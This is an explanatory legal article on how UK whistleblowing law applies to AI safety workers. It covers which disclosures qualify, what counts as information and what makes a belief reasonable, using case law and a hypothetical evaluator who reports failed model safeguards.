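# Qualifying disclosures under the UK Public Interest Disclosure Act and AI safety concerns

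## What the Act protects, and why AI workers ask about it

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 is Great Britain's main whistleblowing statute. It gives workers a legal claim against an employer who punishes them for passing on certain kinds of information in the public interest, such as evidence of a crime or of a danger to somebody's health. The law firm Lewis Silkin traces the Act to a series of scandals and disasters in the 1980s and 1990s in which staff had often known of serious irregularities but kept quiet for fear of the consequences. Nearly all of the 1998 Act inserts provisions into a larger statute, the Employment Rights Act 1996. The core provisions became Part IVA of the 1996 Act (sections 43A to 43L), which has been fully in force since July 1999.

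Part IVA covers England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has its own whistleblowing law, because employment rights are devolved there, according to the government's notice *Whistleblowing Protections for Sexual Harassment*.

People who build and test AI systems have a particular reason to ask what Part IVA covers, because much of what worries them may be dangerous without being against any law. In a hypothetical case, a woman works in London for a frontier AI company, which develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. She does safety evaluation, testing whether a model can do, or is inclined to do, something dangerous. A new model is due for release next week, and she tells her manager that its safeguards failed in 12 of 200 tests (6%) with dangerous requests. No UK law forbids the release. The company releases the model and takes her off the team.

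### From disclosure to protection

To be protected, a worker must first make a *qualifying disclosure*. Section 43B defines this as a disclosure of information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show at least one matter on a fixed list. Parliament added the public interest condition in 2013. The Act calls the matter disclosed the "relevant failure", even when it is a danger to health rather than a breach of the law. A disclosure never qualifies if making it is a criminal offence, or if a legal adviser is disclosing privileged information that came from someone seeking advice.

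A qualifying disclosure becomes a *protected disclosure* if a worker makes it to a recipient allowed by sections 43C to 43H and meets the conditions for that recipient. "Worker" covers more people than "employee", and its definition for whistleblowing is broader still. The conditions get stricter the further the information travels from the workplace. A worker who tells her employer, or tells a lawyer while getting legal advice, has no further test to meet. If the matter is mainly somebody else's responsibility, she may tell that person instead of her employer. Staff of certain public bodies may tell a minister.

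A worker can also go to a "prescribed person". These are mostly regulators, and the Secretary of State names each one for particular subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within those subjects and that the information, with any allegation in it, is substantially true. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body co-ordinates them, so an AI worker may first have to find out which regulator, if any, covers her subject.

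Disclosure to anyone else, a journalist for instance, falls under section 43G. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. One of these conditions must hold as well:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will subject her to a detriment if she goes to the employer or to a prescribed person.
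- No prescribed person exists for the matter, and she reasonably believes that telling her employer would probably lead to someone concealing or destroying the evidence.
- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

Section 43H removes the need for any of these where the failure is "exceptionally serious", an expression that the Act leaves undefined.

The evaluator told her manager, so her disclosure went to her employer, a recipient the Act allows. If she later reported the same 12 failures to a newspaper, she would satisfy the last condition on that list. A tribunal would still have to decide whether going to the press was reasonable, and would consider, among other things, how serious the matter was and what the company had done about her first report.

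Protection consists of two rights. Section 47B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 gives a worker the right not to suffer a detriment, meaning bad treatment short of dismissal, such as removal from a team, because she made a protected disclosure. The section also covers detriment caused by colleagues and the employer's agents. The employer is generally liable for what they do, though it has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent a colleague's conduct. Under section 103A, it is unfair to dismiss an employee mainly because of a protected disclosure, even if she has only just started the job. Workers who are not employees cannot use section 103A, but they can claim under section 47B if the employer ends their contract. Claims go to an employment tribunal, which must also decide whether the employer acted because of the disclosure.

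Employers have no legal duty to act on a disclosure, according to the government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, published in April 2026, although it is good practice to do so. The evaluator may have a claim about her removal from the team, but she could not use Part IVA to stop the model's release.

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), some researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain are protesting against a non-disparagement clause, which bars them from criticising the company for life. Google says that new hires will no longer face restrictions after they leave, but existing contracts stay as they are. The clause cannot stop these researchers from making a protected disclosure,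 but it may well still bind them when what they want to say falls outside the list in section 43B.

### The categories

The list had six categories until 6 April 2026, when sexual harassment became the seventh. Before that, according to the government's factsheet on the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, a worker who reported harassment had to argue that it came under an existing category, such as danger to health and safety. In every category, the disclosure can be about something that has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The examples below are invented.

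| Category in section 43B(1) | AI example |
|---|---|
| (a) A criminal offence | A salesman charges a hospital for safety tests on an AI system, knowing that nobody ran them, which may be fraud. |
| (b) A failure to comply with a legal obligation | A company trains a model on patients' records with no lawful ground for doing so under data protection law. |
| (c) A miscarriage of justice | Face-matching software produces a false match, and a jury convicts a man on the strength of it. |
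| (d) A danger to the health or safety of any individual | A medical chatbot tells patients to take ten times the right dose of a drug. |
| (da) Sexual harassment | An engineer makes sexual pictures of a colleague with the company's image generator and passes them round the office. |
| (e) Damage to the environment | The backup generators of a data centre leak diesel into a river. |
| (f) Deliberate concealment of information about any of the above | A manager deletes the logs of the chatbot's wrong doses before an inspector arrives. |

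Someone who tests models before release will seldom have concerns about miscarriages of justice or environmental damage. She may more often be concerned about crime or breach of a legal obligation, but both depend on some other law. A "legal obligation" is a duty imposed by statute, contract or the common law, so a company that merely falls short of good practice has not breached one.

### Five questions for a tribunal

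Judge Auerbach set out the standard checklist in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Williams v Brown* (2019). (The Employment Appeal Tribunal hears appeals from employment tribunals.) He broke the definition of a qualifying disclosure into five questions:

1. Did the worker disclose information?
2. Did she believe that the disclosure was in the public interest?
3. Was that belief reasonable?
4. Did she believe that the disclosure tended to show one or more of the listed matters?
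5. Was that belief reasonable?

The worker must prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that the answer to each of the five questions is yes. Judge Auerbach advised tribunals to work through all five even where the parties dispute only one. Doing so shows readers which points the two sides accept and makes the tribunal less likely to confuse one question with another. The appeal tribunal used the list again as a helpful summary in *Martin v London Borough of Southwark* (2021).

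Mr Williams met some of the requirements but still lost. He was senior adviser to Michelle Brown, a member of the Welsh Assembly, and had sat on an interview panel that recommended someone other than her brother for a post in her office. In December 2016 he wrote to her that her brother had not made the grade despite her efforts to manipulate the recruitment process. She suspended him that month and dismissed him the following May, giving his conduct as the reason. The employment tribunal accepted that his sentence contained information and that it was in the public interest given the office she held. But he was relying on the crime category, and the tribunal found the sentence too vague to tend to show a crime, because "manipulate" suggests something underhand, which need not be criminal. His claims failed for that reason, and his appeal was also unsuccessful.

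The checklist covers what the worker said, what she believed when she said it and how good her grounds were. It does not require that the crime took place or that the danger was real.

### The Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms or lose their vested equity. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount that the company quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake.

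On 4 June he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind; six stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. They wanted these promises because they thought "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient". Those protections "focus on illegal activity", they wrote, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

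This is roughly right as a description of American law. Sayidali and colleagues describe a patchwork of laws with no single federal whistleblower statute. Protections for private-sector workers mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, though New York's is the exception. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was still before Congress in August 2026, would go further and protect disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

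The British list has had a danger category since 1999. Section 43B(1)(d) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 refers to danger to the health or safety of any individual and, unlike the paragraphs on crime and legal obligations, does not mention illegality. On the wording alone, the letter's complaint does not apply to Part IVA.

British AI workers need that category more than most, because they have little other law to cite. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It also listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers among ten critical gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is now consulting on how Part IVA works and how to reform it. Its consultation, *Whistleblowing*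 (2026), runs until 8 January 2027.

The Act's danger category, paragraph (d), does not mention illegality, yet a parliamentary committee still thinks AI safety whistleblowers lack protection. The evaluator's company broke no law by releasing the model, so she would have to rely mainly on paragraph (d). She would need to persuade a tribunal that she could reasonably take 12 failures in 200 tests as a sign that somebody's health or safety was likely to be in danger.

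## What counts as disclosing information

The first of Judge Auerbach's five questions is whether the worker disclosed information. An accusation is not always enough. Under the Equality Act 2010, by contrast, an employer may not victimise a worker for merely alleging that someone has broken that Act, unless the allegation is both false and made in bad faith. *Whistling to no avail; Protected disclosures post Kilraine v Wandsworth LBC* (2018), an article on the case law, attributes the difference to a second aim of the whistleblowing legislation. Parliament wanted to protect whistleblowers, but it also wanted their concerns to reach somebody who could investigate, and an investigator needs information to start from.

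Under section 43L(3) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, bringing information to someone's attention counts as disclosing it even if they already know it. A company could not defeat a claim by showing that the manager had already seen the failed tests on a dashboard.

### Allegations and facts

For some years tribunals drew a sharp line between information and allegation, following the Employment Appeal Tribunal's 2009 decision in *Cavendish Munro Professional Risks Management Ltd v Geduld*. Mr Geduld owned an insurance broking company with two other people, who removed him as a director. After about a month of failed negotiations, his solicitors wrote to them proposing a settlement and threatening legal action, but described his complaints only in general terms. The company dismissed him at once. An employment tribunal accepted that the letter was a protected disclosure, but the appeal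 tribunal disagreed. It held that giving information means conveying facts, and that the letter only set out his position in a dispute.

In its example of an imaginary hospital, "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" is information, whereas "You are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" is an allegation.

Real complaints usually mix information with allegations. The leading authority is now the Court of Appeal's decision in *Karen Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018). Ms Kilraine managed projects to raise standards in schools. In December 2009 she wrote a letter complaining of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining". In June 2010 she emailed human resources to say that her line manager had not supported her when she reported a safeguarding issue at a meeting, and she quoted the manager's reply. The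 employment tribunal ruled that both messages were allegations and so could not be information.

Lord Justice Sales held that this was a mistake, since a statement can be both information and an allegation. To qualify, a statement needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of tending to show one of the matters listed in section 43B. Tribunals must judge that on all the facts of the case. He pointed out that even the remark about the dirty wards could be an allegation if the hospital disputed it.

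Ms Kilraine still lost. Her December letter was too vague, because "inappropriate" can mean almost anything and the letter contained little else. Her June email contained enough facts, but they did not tend to show a breach of the laws she relied on, which required the council to have general arrangements for protecting children. One manager being unhelpful at one meeting did not suggest that the council lacked those arrangements. A long table of an AI model's test scores could fail for the same reason if nothing in it tended to show a danger or anything else on the list.

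Context can supply facts that the words leave out. In Sales's example, a worker takes her manager to a ward, points at needles and blades lying around, and says the hospital is not complying with health and safety requirements. Her statement would qualify. A tester's statement that "this isn't safe" would probably qualify too, if she had just opened the log of failed tests on her manager's screen. She would have to explain the context in her claim form and her evidence, so that the employer had a fair chance to dispute it.

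An expert's opinion can also be information. *Whistling to no avail* discusses Western Union Payment Services v Anastasiou (2014), in which a senior salesman told an internal investigation that his company had roughly a 30% chance of meeting a target of 10,000 new outlets unless it changed its approach. He based this estimate on his experience and knowledge of what was happening, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed that he had given information. An evaluator's estimate of how often users will get past a safeguard would probably count on the same basis.

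The article nevertheless criticises *Kilraine* for demanding too much from people who are just starting to raise a concern. Its example is a nurse who tells hospital managers that a named doctor is putting patients at risk. He asks for an urgent meeting but withholds the details until he knows whether the managers will keep them confidential. On a strict view, he has made only an allegation and would have no protection if the hospital punished him before the meeting. A tester in the same position would be safer including at least one specific fact in her first message.

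### Hints and questions

People who soften a concern to keep good relations may end up disclosing no information. Dray Simpson, a salesman at an investment bank, said that he had warned colleagues about front-running (trading ahead of a client's large order to profit from the change in price). He relied on 37 communications in *Dray Simpson v Cantor Fitzgerald Europe* (Court of Appeal, 2020), but the employment tribunal had found that none was a protected disclosure. In one chat message he had written that he was not sure the desk's way of doing things was "most efficient". The tribunal did not believe that this referred to a breach of regulations. He had also emailed colleagues links about fraud cases, which he later described as an oblique warning. The tribunal called that "cryptic in the extreme" and thought the emails read more like gossip.

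Another message, to the head of compliance, described a hypothetical trade and asked whether it raised any issues. The employment tribunal held that this was just a query. On the first appeal, the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave two examples of the difference between a query and a disclosure, which Jeremy Lewis quotes in Littleton Chambers' *Simpson v Cantor Fitzgerald*. An employee who reports seeing a colleague falsify the year-end results, and asks whether the manager agrees that this is fraud, has disclosed information. If he reports only that the colleague opened the results, and asks whether that raises any concerns, he probably has not.

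Lewis objects that this gives too much weight to form, because whistleblowers have good reasons to sound cautious. The Court of Appeal accepted that the employment tribunal might have distinguished too rigidly between queries and information, but Simpson lost anyway because he had no reasonable belief that there had been a breach. A tester can safely end with a question after stating the facts: "The safeguards missed 12 of 200 dangerous requests. Are we still releasing next week?"

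### Chat threads, tickets and test reports

Tribunals can read separate messages together as one disclosure. In an AI company, these might be a test report with the figures, a ticket with the explanation and a chat thread with the objection. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Norbrook Laboratories (GB) Ltd v Shaw* (2014), a manager had sent three emails about his staff having to drive in snow. None would have qualified alone, but Mrs Justice Slade held that they could qualify together because an earlier message can be "embedded" in a later one.

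He had sent the first two emails to the health and safety manager and the third to human resources. The difference in recipients did not matter, because the third email referred to the earlier ones and its recipient must have known that they existed. Slade suggested that the employer would have had a better argument if the recipient could reasonably have been unaware of them.

In *Simpson*, the Court of Appeal confirmed that messages can in principle be combined and that whether to combine them is a question of fact for the tribunal. It is less clear how closely the messages must be linked. In *Robinson v Al Qasmi* (2020), the appeal tribunal suggested that a later message brings in an earlier one only if it mentions the earlier message, encloses it or refers to it by necessary implication. Littleton Chambers' commentary calls this test arguably too strict, and the Court of Appeal did not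 address it in *Simpson*. Ms Kilraine also wanted the court to read her letter with her other complaints, but she never identified which complaints or what facts they added.

Suppose a tester files a report listing 12 failures and two days later writes in a chat thread, "We can't release it like this." If her message links to the report, a tribunal can easily read the two together. If she sends the same words without a link to a director who doesn't know about the report, she has probably given him only an opinion.

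### Rewriting a vague warning

The table below starts with a complaint that would almost certainly fail and adds facts to it. It assumes that the recipient has only the message. The poisonous gas in the last row is an extra assumption.

| Message | Likely assessment |
|---|---|
| "We are being reckless with this model." | An opinion with no facts behind it. |
| "We are being reckless with this model. The safeguards don't work." | It identifies a problem, but is hardly more specific than the hospital allegation. |
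| "We are being reckless with this model. The safeguards failed in this week's tests." | Somebody could check this, but it leaves out how often they failed and what they are supposed to prevent. |
| "We are being reckless with this model. The safeguards failed in 12 of 200 tests with dangerous requests." | This is specific, though a stranger to the project would have to guess what the danger is. |
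| "We are being reckless with this model. The safeguards failed in 12 of 200 tests with dangerous requests. Each time, the model explained how to make a poisonous gas at home. We release it to the public next week." | Even a stranger can see what went wrong and how it might hurt someone. |

The word "reckless" can stay in every version. Since *Kilraine*, an accusation does no harm to a message that also contains enough fact.

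The evaluator's statement to her manager was close to the fourth version. Her manager presumably knows what the 200 requests were and when the release is due, so the context supplies most of what she left out. She has very probably disclosed information.

### Proving that a system is weak

Testers may want to demonstrate a problem as well as describe it. Michael Evans, who taught technology at Bolton School, wanted to show that the school's computer network was insecure. According to Barnett (2006), in *When is disclosure not disclosure*, he got permission and then disabled some of the network's service accounts from a pupil's PC. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Unfair dismissal and protected disclosure* reports only that he told his head of department what he intended to do, and told the headmaster afterwards. The school gave him a formal warning. He resigned and claimed that the school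 had in effect dismissed him and had punished him for disclosing a breach of its data protection duties.

In 2006, the Court of Appeal ruled against Evans in *Bolton School v Evans*. It gave "disclosure" its ordinary meaning and accepted that the school had warned him for his "irresponsible conduct", not for telling it that its system was insecure. According to Brightmine's *Bolton School v Evans*, protection does not cover conduct designed to show that the worker's belief is reasonable.

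The evaluator ran tests that were part of her job, so her company has no separate misconduct to discipline her for. A tester would be in a weaker position if she logged in with a colleague's password to show that anyone could reach an unreleased model, or copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to her own laptop to show that nothing prevented it. Her report about weak security might qualify, but the company could still discipline her for the login or the copying if that was its real reason. If Barnett is right that Evans had permission, that permission did not protect him. A tester who goes beyond her usual work should therefore get written permission for the exact test she plans to run.

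Employers cannot rely on this rule whenever a whistleblower annoys them. Littleton Chambers' commentary notes several decisions that call for care in separating a disclosure from the way the worker made it. One of them, Riley v Belmont Green Finance (2020), required more than ordinary unreasonable conduct.

*Whistleblowing Law and Practice* (Lewis, Bowers and colleagues, 2020) notes that the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive envisages immunity for people who copy or remove documents they had lawful access to, even in breach of contract. The British legislation does not protect this way of gathering evidence in itself.

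Lewis and colleagues also discuss *Bilsbrough v Berry Marketing Services* (2019), which tests the limits of the *Bolton School* rule. An employee had told a senior manager about a software flaw and was researching how to report it to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. His employer suspended him before he reported it. An employment tribunal upheld his complaint about the suspension, reasoning that the research was an integral part of making a disclosure and that his right to freedom of expression covered it. Lewis and colleagues see strong policy reasons for the result but find it hard to reconcile with *Bolton School*. The decision does not bind other tribunals.

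### Reports made as part of the job

Safety evaluators routinely report dangers as part of their job, and Part IVA has no exception for such reports. Section 43B covers "any disclosure of information", and under section 43L(3) it makes no difference if the manager was expecting the results.

Irish law does exclude some matters that it is the worker's own function to detect, investigate or prosecute, under the Protected Disclosures Act 2014. Lewis and colleagues observe that this removes protection from people whose ordinary duties include making disclosures that would be protected in the UK. Aston v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police (2019), which they also describe, is consistent with that view of UK law. A detective inspector investigating fellow officers submitted briefing documents to his superiors as part of his ordinary duties, and an employment tribunal treated these as disclosures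 by him.

In a July 2026 guide, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people in AI companies who raise concerns, called for express protection for reports made as part of the job. In Great Britain, such a provision would probably confirm existing law, but it would save testers from having to argue the point. They would still have to show that the report was the reason the company punished them. A tester who had filed 50 similar reports without trouble, for example, would need to explain why the company punished her for the next one.

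*Aston* also matters to people who write reports in teams. Two colleagues who had helped the inspector with the documents claimed that they had made the disclosures too. The tribunal rejected this for two briefing documents that did not mention them. It took a different view of a draft report that had only the inspector's name on it but made clear that all three had contributed. Lewis and colleagues question why the recipient's knowledge should determine who made a disclosure. Until the point is settled, it is safer for a safety report to name everyone who contributed to it.

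### Criminal disclosures and legal privilege

Under section 43B(3), a disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime, however much factual information it contains. In AI work, this exclusion is most likely to matter where official secrets are involved. For example, a company might use classified government material to test what information a model can give about nuclear weapons, and an employee who gave that material to a newspaper could commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989. Breaking a confidentiality clause in a contract is not in itself a crime, so the exclusion does not apply to it.

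A criminal offence disqualifies a disclosure only if the worker commits it by making the disclosure. If a tester hacks into a server and tells her manager what she found, the hacking may be criminal, but telling the manager usually is not. Her disclosure could still qualify, although under *Bolton School* her employer could discipline her for the hacking.

The exclusion for legal advisers, in section 43B(4), preserves legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential. Suppose the company tells its in-house lawyer about the 12 failures and asks whether it could be liable for harm that the new model causes. If he passes on what the company told him, his disclosure does not qualify. The evaluator learned of the failures by running the tests, so section 43B(4) does not exclude her disclosure of them, even if the company has sent the same results to its lawyers.

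## What makes a belief reasonable

Judge Auerbach's last two questions are whether the worker believed that her information tended to show one of the listed matters, and whether a person in her position could reasonably believe it.

Tribunals still make mistakes in applying this test. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026), an accountant had told her firm that the subcontractor checking her work could not legally serve as a company director and did not belong to a professional accounting body. The employment tribunal rejected her whistleblowing claims partly because it saw no proof of a crime or a breach of a legal obligation. Lord Fairley, the appeal tribunal's president, held that this was the wrong approach, because the employment tribunal had given its own opinion on whether anything on the statutory list had happened and had made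 no finding about what she believed. He sent her detriment claim to a new tribunal, but her dismissal claim still failed because the firm had dismissed her mainly over her performance and her inability to work with the subcontractor. Employment Cases Update's *Khan v (1) Novai Limited (2) Rawlingson* (2026) reports another successful appeal, in which the appeal tribunal found the assessment of the worker's disclosures "wholly insufficient".

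### Whether she really believed it

A worker can be angry about a dangerous practice without believing that it puts anyone at risk. Dr Therese William, a consultant who treated newborn babies in Lewisham, emailed her divisional director in 2019 with several complaints, including that the department had turned down feeding guidelines she had spent four months writing. The employment tribunal thought she was upset that her work had been rejected, since she had never suggested that the guidelines the department chose put babies at risk. In *Dr Therese Mary William v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2024), Mr Justice Bourne of the Employment Appeal Tribunal took this to mean that she did not hold the necessary belief, and he upheld the tribunal's finding.

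An AI researcher could lose her claim in the same way if she complained that her company had replaced a test she designed with one bought from another laboratory. Unless she thought the new test would miss dangers that hers would catch, she would have a grievance but no belief about anyone's safety.

What a worker writes later can also count against her. Dr Soh, a lecturer at Imperial College, told the college that students had said a colleague told them what would be in the exam. When the college began disciplinary proceedings against her for making a vexatious allegation, she wrote that she had never accused him of anything improper. The employment tribunal found that she did not believe he was undermining the exams. Her barrister later said that the letter was defensive and that she had always believed him guilty of misconduct. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Soh v Imperial College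 of Science, Technology & Medicine* (2015), Judge Richardson held that the employment tribunal was entitled to make its finding, partly because of the letter. A tester who takes back a warning to save her job may create the same kind of evidence.

### "Tends to show"

Dr Soh nevertheless won this part of her appeal. The tribunal had considered whether she believed her colleague was undermining the exams, when it should have considered whether she believed her information tended to show this. Judge Richardson distinguished "I believe X is true" from "I believe that this information tends to show X is true". Someone who passes on another person's account may be unable to check it, but can still make a qualifying disclosure if she reasonably believes it tends to show something on the list. Whether the worker believes the allegation is true is still useful evidence, but it is not conclusive.

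"Tends to show" therefore requires much less than proof. A tester can believe that her results point to a danger while accepting, and saying, that more tests might clear the model. Parklane Plowden's *REASONING WITH BELIEF*, an article by barristers, describes the email at the centre of *Martin v London Borough of Southwark*. In it, a teacher told his head teacher that staff seemed to be working more hours than the statutory guidance allowed, but added that "clearly I may be missing something". The article argues that a tribunal can judge a belief fairly only by considering it from the worker's position. Engineers often write as tentatively as Mr Martin did, and they can include such a caveat while still believing that their figures tend to show a problem.

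Specific facts also help to establish that a belief is reasonable. According to a passage from *Kilraine* quoted in Addleshaw Goddard's *whistleblowing information and allegations*, a worker will probably have a reasonable belief if she genuinely believes her information tends to show a listed matter and gives enough specific facts to be capable of showing it.

### Beliefs that turn out to be wrong

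The first of the leading cases is *Darnton v University of Surrey* (2002). Times Higher Education's *Whistleblowers* (2002) reports that the university sacked Geoffrey Darnton, a lecturer, after he complained to the vice-chancellor about harassment and mismanagement in his department. The employment tribunal considered whether his allegations were correct and ruled against him. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was the wrong test. According to Times Higher Education, Judge Serota said that reasonable belief depends on "facts as understood by the worker, not as actually found to be the case", and he sent the case to a new tribunal.

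The judge refused to read a "substantially true" condition into section 43B because Part IVA includes that condition in the sections on disclosures to regulators and the press but not in section 43B.

Whether a disclosure is true is still evidence of whether the worker's belief was reasonable. If a worker says she saw something herself and the tribunal finds it never happened, she will struggle to show that she reasonably believed it. Judge Serota added that the more direct knowledge a worker claims, the more her own belief in the facts matters. A tester who writes "I ran these tests and 12 failed" can expect closer questioning about the number than a colleague who writes "I hear that some tests failed".

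Five years later, the Court of Appeal's *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) concerned a worker who may have been wrong about the law. Mr Babula, an American, took over a business course at a London college in 2004. Students told him that his predecessor had taught religion instead of the syllabus and had told Muslim students that he wished for an attack in London like that of 11 September. Mr Babula reported this to the CIA and the FBI and told the college he had done so. He said he believed the man had committed the offence of inciting racial hatred. The tribunal chairman struck out that claim because the remarks could at worst have stirred up religious hatred, which was not then a crime. An earlier appeal decision, *Kraus v Penna* (2003), had held that workers had no protection if the legal obligation they relied on did not exist.

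The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning in *Babula v Waltham Forest College*. In a passage that tribunals still use, Lord Justice Wall explained that "belief" is subjective, meaning what the particular worker believed, whereas "reasonable" sets an objective test. A belief can pass that test even if it is wrong. Guy Dehn, director of the charity Public Concern at Work, told the Law Gazette (2007) that the old rule, if taken seriously, would have required workers to get legal advice before blowing the whistle.

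Lord Justice Wall also said that "reasonable belief" has the same meaning in every category. A company therefore cannot defeat a claim about danger to health or safety just by showing that its model did not go on to harm anyone. It would have to challenge what the worker believed when she made the disclosure, or her grounds for believing it.

### What an expert should know

*Darnton* and *Babula* left open how much a worker ought to find out before making a disclosure. The answer depends on the worker's expertise and knowledge. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), Judge McMullen imagined a healthy young man who goes into hospital with a sports injury and dies on the operating table. An ordinary observer might reasonably believe that somebody had done something wrong. An experienced surgeon who knows the risks of the operation,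 and perhaps what happened during it, might have no reasonable basis for that belief.

Judge McMullen said that this "works both ways". Insiders know more than outsiders about their organisation, so their views deserve respect. But he expected the surgeon to look at all the material, including the records, before making a disclosure.

Dr Korashi, an obstetrician and gynaecologist, told the police that four patients had died through a colleague's gross negligence, but the colleague had not operated on three of them. A professor who reviewed the records found no connection between the deaths and the colleague's competence, and thought that Dr Korashi had made the allegation without knowing what the records contained. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the employment tribunal could find his belief unreasonable, and his failure to read the records would have been enough on its own.

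Dr Korashi had gone to the police, so he also had to meet the "substantially true" condition for each of his allegations. Solicitors Journal's *Jackson v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police* reports that the appeal tribunal later approved assessing that condition qualitatively. The officer in that case lost because he lacked a reasonable belief in his central allegations, and the tribunal had not required him to believe a fixed percentage of what he disclosed. A tester who speaks to her manager does not have to meet the condition, but Judge McMullen's expectation that experts will look at the evidence still applies to her, because he set it out when discussing section 43B itself.

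In the Employment Appeal Tribunal case *Phoenix House Ltd v Stockman & Anor* (2016), an accountant at a charity had brought a grievance about how the finance director treated her. The employment tribunal found that she had a "subjective reasonable belief" in her complaint. On appeal, Mr Justice Mitting said that there is no such thing. A tribunal should start with the facts as she believed them, decide whether it was reasonable for her to believe them, and then decide whether those facts gave her reasonable grounds for her complaint. Because she had been personally involved in everything she complained about, the tribunal could compare her beliefs with what had happened.

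Mitting wrote of a reasonable belief "in the truth of the complaints", which is stricter than the statute's wording. Judge Richardson's version in *Soh* is closer to section 43B and probably the safer guide. Mitting's point about personal involvement is the part of his judgment that matters most to testers, because someone who ran the tests cannot easily explain a wrong number as a reasonable misunderstanding.

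Dr William had this difficulty with the rest of her email. She wrote that an audit had confirmed that her unit's rate of a serious bowel disease was above the national average, but the audit had compared the unit with high-income countries in general. She had supervised it herself, so, as the employment tribunal noted, she had not misread somebody else's study. She also wrote that there had been "few deaths" after a colleague fed babies inappropriately. In evidence she could point to only one death, and nothing showed that the feeding had caused it. The tribunal accepted that a worker can sometimes have a reasonable belief without evidence, but thought this "far harder" in her own specialism.

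Mr Justice Bourne thought that the finding about the disease rate might have been harsh on its own. He upheld the decision because the email as a whole contained deliberate exaggeration, above all about the deaths, even though she had some genuine concerns. An AI tester would run the same risk if she compared a new model only with her company's last one but wrote that it was the least safe on the market.

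Employment Cases Update's *Capeling v TFX Group Ltd* (2026) describes a more recent health and safety case, in which an employee reported that her company lacked certain contracts and said that this put patients at risk, but did not explain how. The appeal tribunal held that her general assertion was not enough. It added that the employment tribunal could find it unreasonable for someone with her position and knowledge to believe that the contracts affected patients' safety. Testers often leave out the same explanation because everyone on their team already knows why a failed safeguard matters.

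### When the experts disagree

AI researchers disagree about how likely AI models are to cause severe harm, and how soon. An employer might argue that a worker's fear of such harm is speculative. She could reply that many serious researchers share her fear, and the case law gives that reply some support. Under *Babula*, the tribunal does not have to decide which researchers are right. It does have to consider what someone in her position would reasonably believe (*Korashi*), and the views of well-informed people in her field are good evidence of that.

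Other people's expertise can help show that a whistleblower's belief was reasonable. The Employment Appeal Tribunal (2024) considered an application for interim relief, a temporary order that a worker can seek before the full hearing. The employment tribunal had thought the claimant likely to show that he reasonably believed there was a breach of a legal obligation, given advice he had received from a regulator. Published research can support a belief in a similar way, though less directly than advice on one's own case.

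A company's own publications may help even more. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. If a company has published such a warning about its own model, its lawyers will find it awkward to argue that no reasonable employee could share the concern. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested.

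Such statements cannot support a claim alone. They are about what certain models might do, whereas section 43B is about what the worker's information tends to show, so she has to connect the two. If a risk report explains that a model would be dangerous without working safeguards, and her tests suggest that the safeguards do not work, together they suggest that the model is dangerous. A worker who had only read the report would be in a position closer to Mrs Capeling's.

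The company can use the same documents against her. A risk report may describe a danger but conclude that the risk is low because the company also monitors accounts and blocks suspicious users. Or the company may have published an experiment in which novices with access to the model did no better in a laboratory than novices without it. A safety specialist who had read either document would need a reason for still being worried, such as the experiment having used an older model. If she ignored the document, or never opened it although reading it was part of her job, the company would rely on *Korashi*.

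A tester does not have to survey the whole field before she makes a disclosure. Judge McMullen had in mind the records of the patients concerned, and he said that reasonableness depends on the circumstances facing the worker at the time. If a release were a week away, a tribunal would probably expect the tester to have read her own results and anything obviously relevant to them.

### Three people with the same belief

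Suppose three people each tell a manager that the new model will give the public instructions that could get somebody killed. One is the model's evaluator, another is an engineer on a different team who has heard about her results, and the third is a contractor who has read ten of the model's replies.

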